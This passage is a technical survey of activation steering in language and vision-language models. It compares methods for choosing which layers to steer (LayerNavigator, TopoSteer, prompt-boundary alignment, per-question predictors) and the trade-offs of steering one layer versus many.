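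In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) steered every token of the prompt and the answer. Their vectors are differences between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to visual questions. For each new question, they combined the vectors from the most similar stored examples. In a sweep of all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, steering improved accuracy only between layers 11 and 20. At layer 16, it raised average accuracy on four tasks from 50.9% to 68.0%, while an ordinary CAA vector slightly lowered it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they chose layer 4 based on the sweep, and steering there raised accuracy from 77.4% to 80.8%.

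Some of these gains may come from changing how the model chooses an answer rather than from better use of the picture. Most or all of the benefit disappeared when Chen and colleagues built vectors from different instructions instead of right and wrong answers. This explanation would also fit the middle-layer peak of multiple-choice steering in text models.

The table compares the best depths with those from earlier experiments:

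| Tokens edited | Model | Target | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Class of object | Early to middle |
| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Concepts from image regions | 0.26 and 0.52, nearly equal |
| Image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Emotion of a face | 0.25 |
| Image | Ministral 3 8B | Emotion of a face | 0.4 |
| Image | InternVL3.5-8B | Emotion of a face | 0.5 |
| All | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answers to visual questions | 0.35–0.65 |
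| All | Qwen2-VL-7B | Answers to visual questions | 0.15 |
| Text | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Emotion of the reply | 0.67–0.74 |

The image-token peaks tend to be earlier, but Qwen2-VL is a clear exception, and no two rows differ only in which tokens the researchers edited. In LLaVA-1.5, the depths for image tokens and for all tokens overlap. Results near the end of the network are more consistent. In every model tested there, editing only the image tokens had little effect, while steering text could still change the output.

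## Tests of methods for choosing layers

Several methods are meant to predict the best layers to steer without steering the model. They can help rule out poor layers, but none reliably finds the best one, and in some models a random choice works about as well. A reliable method would be most useful for steering more than one layer, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

Probe accuracy and the logit lens are the simplest predictors of which layer to steer, and each works for some models and targets but not others. Newer methods reuse the pairs of examples that produced the steering vector. The activations for these pairs are already available, so scoring every layer takes almost no extra compute.

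### LayerNavigator

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, give each layer a score with two parts:

S = D + C

D measures how well the examples with the behaviour separate from those without it along the steering vector. D = B/(B + W), where B is the spread between the averages of the two groups and W is the average spread within a group. C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference for each pair. Both D and C have a maximum of 1. According to the method, steering works best where the groups are far apart and the differences for the pairs point in similar directions.

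*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compared the layer chosen by LayerNavigator with the best layer from a full sweep. For mean-difference vectors, the choice was within two layers of the best in eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, and 23 layers away in the ninth. Le and Le then reworded the example questions, using synonyms and misspellings picked to make steering fail. The average distance from the best layer rose from 3.6 to 8.1 layers. In some cases LayerNavigator's choice moved only a few layers while the distance grew by 15, so the best layer must have moved too.

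Ordinary rewording would probably do less harm than changes chosen to cause failure. Distance from the best layer is also an imperfect measure of how bad a choice is, because a distant layer can steer almost as well.

Hundia and colleagues used class separation alone, measured with a different formula:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √[(s₊² + s₋²)/2]

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups along the steering vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. With groups of equal size, D = d′²/(d′² + 4), so D and d′ rank the layers in the same order. On multiple-choice questions, trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best raised the median share of the possible gain from 83% to 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. The method did worst on hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the hallucination score from 0.36 to 0.66, while the best layer overall reached 0.80.

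### TopoSteer

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that can give the opposite ranking. It treats the difference for each pair of examples as a point. A layer's score is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of straight links that joins all the points. The method therefore ranks layers higher when their differences are more spread out.

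Suppose two layers each have four pairs of examples, and every example without the behaviour has an activation of (0, 0). The differences then equal the activations of the examples with the behaviour:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | (1, 0), (7, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) |
| Steering vector | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Separation, D | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Consistency, C | 0.99 | 0.90 |
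| LayerNavigator score | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| Length of the tree | 4.2 | 12.7 |

LayerNavigator chooses layer A and TopoSteer chooses layer B. Before rescaling, the tree in layer A has three links of length √2, and those in layer B are three times as long. TopoSteer rescales each entry of the activations to the same spread before measuring the tree, which changes the lengths to 5.1 for layer A and 7.0 for layer B, so the length for layer B is still greater.

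Nguyen and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the group averages stay fixed and the variation between examples grows, the tree gets longer and D falls. The proof does not show which of the two scores predicts steering better. In the example, both layers have the same steering vector, so the better layer depends on how the rest of the network responds to it.

There is also a reason to doubt that the tree measures steerability, so support for TopoSteer must come from its results. Subtracting (4, 0) from every difference in layer B would leave a steering vector of zero, which cannot change anything, yet the tree would still have a length of 12.7. Rescaling does not fix this, because it makes the tree shorter when the two groups are further apart.

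### Results on five models

Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on six personality traits with yes-or-no questions. They computed the vectors and scores from about 700 pairs of examples and tested on 100 held-out questions. They steered one, two or three layers with a coefficient of 1 and measured the probability of the answer that matched the trait. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over steering one, two and three layers. The unit-length version of TopoSteer first scales every difference to a length of 1, so only their directions matter.

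| Layers chosen by | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.7 | 77.6 | 64.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 |
| Random choice | 73.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Separation only | 76.5 | 81.8 | 59.1 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| LayerNavigator | 76.8 | 84.2 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| TopoSteer | 78.2 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 77.2 | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 83.5 |

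In the reported results, the unit-length version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. The standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven.

Unit-length TopoSteer's advantage over LayerNavigator comes mostly from Qwen 3B, where it led by an average of 11.5 points. In the other four models, its average lead was about half a point. Both methods beat random choice in 13 of the 15 comparisons, so both scores seem to contain some useful information, but the gains over random layers were often small.

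In Qwen 7B, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Every result, including those for random layers, was between 85.0% and 86.8%, compared with 85.2% without steering, so comparing the rules in this model cannot show which is better.

The gain was large in Qwen 3B. When three layers were steered for conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6%, while unit-length TopoSteer chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, and scored 84.9%. Steering this late mostly changes the scores of individual words. If the unsteered model favoured "No", for example, a late push towards "Yes" could correct that bias and raise the average without affecting how the model handles the trait. Scoring questions with a "Yes" answer separately from those with a "No" answer would test this explanation.

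Choosing layers by class separation alone beat choosing them at random in only 5 of the 15 comparisons, although Hundia and colleagues had found almost the same ranking very useful. One likely reason is that Hundia and colleagues tried five steering coefficients at each chosen layer, while Nguyen and colleagues always used a coefficient of 1, which may have been too weak or too strong at some layers. Hundia and colleagues also did not compare their choices with random layers from the limited range they searched, and those layers might have done fairly well too.

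### Agreement at the end of the prompt

Robertson and colleagues predict useful layers from the model's state just before it starts to write. They gave the model opposite instructions, one to show a concept and one to avoid it, followed by the same question. With five pairs of instructions and 100 questions, this produced 500 differences at each layer. Their score, prompt-boundary alignment, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these differences:

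A = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

N is the number of differences, and the sum covers each pair dᵢ and dⱼ once. Activations from the end of the prompt were used only to choose layers. The steering vector came from activations averaged over the model's responses, which steered better.

Layers with high alignment were more likely to steer well at a suitable coefficient, and the best layers differed between concepts. The researchers then used a search program that picks each new combination of layer and coefficient based on earlier results. They tested 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Searching all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score found in that search, compared with 8.2 when searching only the 15 layers with the highest alignment.

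Searching fewer layers usually takes less time even if the layers are badly chosen, so the quality of the final result matters more. Restricting the search changed the best score by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average. This small change is most impressive in the Llama model, where the search skipped 65 of the 80 layers. But the restriction clearly hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Most of these failures occurred when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the response followed different patterns across layers. An experimenter can check for this before steering and search more layers if necessary. Searching the middle 15 layers instead would be a useful comparison.

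Prompt-boundary alignment and unit-length TopoSteer make nearly opposite predictions. For two differences a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b)

so differences that agree in direction are close together and usually have a short tree. One method looks for agreement and the other for disagreement, yet each did well in its own tests.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Robertson and colleagues scored open-ended responses and recorded activations before the answer. Nguyen and colleagues scored a single word and recorded activations after a "Yes" or "No". Their activation differences therefore include the difference between those two words, and its sign depends on which answer matches the trait. This split the activation differences into two equal groups at all 32 layers of Llama 8B. Removing the yes/no component did not make TopoSteer and LayerNavigator rank the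 layers similarly, so it is not the main reason those two methods disagree. Nobody has yet compared TopoSteer and prompt-boundary alignment on the same task.

### A different layer for each input

All these rules choose one set of layers for a whole task. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 13 behaviours with CAA and found that the best layer varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer for the behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

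Steerability here is the slope of a line fitted to the model's preference for the target answer at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. But finding that layer requires trying every layer and knowing the target answer.

To avoid this, they trained a small network to predict the best layer from a separate text model's numerical summary of the prompt. On new questions, using the predicted layers raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%), only a fraction of the possible gain. Changing the vector for each question while keeping the layer fixed helped more, with scores of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen. Changing both the vector and the layer gave the best results, 2.36 and 2.07.

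In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended the idea to several layers. For each question, they tested all 4,960 sets of three layers in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Combining the three layers that worked best individually did nearly as well as using the best set. The effective layers were close together near the middle and had similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity above 0.6, so one could often replace another.

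The best set of three layers included one of the network's first three, where steering did almost nothing, in a third of the Llama questions that still had room for improvement and in 61% of such questions for Aya. These sets in effect steered only two layers. When the third layer in the best set came from the middle of the network, it added seven or eight points.

Their predictor, which does not need the right answer, achieved 93% of the best possible gain in Llama and 65% in Aya. LayerNavigator's fixed layers lowered the average score on three of the six Aya tasks. However, a fixed set of layers can be better than a prediction for each question. For conscientiousness in Aya, the three layers with the highest average effect raised the probability of the target answer by 39.2 points, compared with 26.2 for the predictor, while LayerNavigator's layers lowered it by 9.1. The 39.2-point gain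 is too favourable, because the researchers chose those three layers using the same 32 questions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this predictor with the standard version of TopoSteer on their own five models. The predictor averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes for the full test, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. The unit-length version of TopoSteer, which they left out of the comparison, averages 81.5% on the same tasks. Its average is that high because of a large gain in Qwen 3B, and the predictor is ahead in the other four models. In Qwen 7B, where no fixed choice of layers made much difference, the predictor reached 89.0%. So that model does respond to steering, but the useful layers may vary too much between questions for one fixed set to work.

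### One layer or many

Steering several layers can produce a larger effect than steering one, and may help where a single-layer edit fades. In Llama 8B, Nguyen and colleagues got 85.8% from three random layers, compared with 83.4% from the best rule for choosing a single layer. But each layer received a full-strength vector, so the total steering strength was also greater. In Llama 3B, LayerNavigator's score rose from 73.8% with one layer to 81.4% with two and then fell to 75.1% with three.

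Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared one layer with all layers. Their vectors come from small fine-tuned changes to the model's weights, called adapters. If s is the strength of an adapter and h(s) is the activation at some layer, then for small s

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s · h′(0)

The derivative h′(0) is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the adapter takes effect. Averaging it over many prompts gives each layer a steering vector that imitates the fine-tuning.

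The researchers trained adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and sophisticated language. They steered towards one, two or all three styles, and classifiers judged whether the output showed each one. The table gives the percentage of outputs that did:

| Model | Style | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Analogies | 42.2 | 66.0 |
| | Bullet points | 74.2 | 89.8 |
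| | Sophisticated language | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| | Average | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Analogies | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | Bullet points | 60.1 | 56.9 |
| | Sophisticated language | 35.4 | 45.6 |
| | Average | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Analogies | 16.6 | 0.3 |
| | Bullet points | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| | Sophisticated language | 47.5 | 41.2 |
| | Average | 42.5 | 35.4 |

Steering all layers clearly helped in Qwen, made little difference on average in Gemma and hurt in Mistral. Most of Mistral's decline came from analogies, which almost disappeared. The vectors also differed in how they were trained, since the all-layer vectors came from adapters trained throughout the network and the single-layer vectors came from an adapter at one layer. The classifiers detect style, so the scores do not measure whether the text remained coherent.

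Kunda and colleagues also calculated how evenly the steering was spread over the layers. They used the effective number of layers, 1/Σp², where p is each layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors. Four vectors of equal length, for example, give 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. The effective number averaged 7.4 in Qwen, 11.1 in Mistral and 20.3 in Gemma. All-layer steering worked best in Qwen, where it was most concentrated, but it worked worst in Mistral, not in Gemma, where it was most evenly spread. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

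Testing each layer first can keep multi-layer steering from lowering accuracy. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that changing individual neurons in every layer of a 36-layer model lowered accuracy from 31.56% to 29.41%, while changing them only in the 21 layers that had helped on validation data raised it to 32.92%. The best single layer had added 1.17 points in validation, close to this 1.36-point gain, so the other 20 layers brought little further benefit.

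Too much total steering can also ruin the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted cases where steering raised the perplexity of the model's explanation by more than 100. Of 942 such cases, 915 came from one trait in Llama at full strength: 30 with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five. When they reduced the strength at each layer as they added layers, the same trait produced no more than 17. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the total strength of the steering rather than the number of layers.

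Another possible problem is that steering an early layer changes the activations for which the later vectors were built. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by recalculating the vectors and scores after adding each vector. With three layers and the unit-length version, recalculating raised the result by 0.9 points in Llama 8B, lowered it by 4.3 points in Llama 3B and made little difference in the three Qwen models. Outdated vectors therefore do not seem to be the main limitation in these tests.

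### When a sweep is still the better choice

A rule based on example activations can identify layers where a behaviour has a clear and consistent direction, but it does not measure how later layers respond to steering in that direction. Even if the rule predicts the best layer, the model may not normally use the behaviour's representation there. The rule may favour a range of depths that happens to suit the model. Comparisons with random layers and a fixed depth help to rule this out.

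For multiple-choice questions, sweeping the layers on held-out examples usually takes so little compute that no rule is needed. A sweep is also safer than a rule for a new model, or for a vector that people will rely on, because no rule has worked consistently across models. The sweep should test several steering strengths and measure coherence, and the final score should come from questions that weren't used to choose the layer.

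Rules for choosing layers are most useful for open-ended text, where every setting requires new responses and a judge to score them. With 22 layers, five strengths and 32 validation prompts, a full sweep requires 3,520 responses. Testing only the three layers with the highest d′ requires 480. Hundia and colleagues found that this shortlist recovered a median of 90% to 100% of the possible gain on open-ended text, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. Testing a few layers from other parts of the network as well would add only 160 responses per layer and could reveal a better region that the rule missed.
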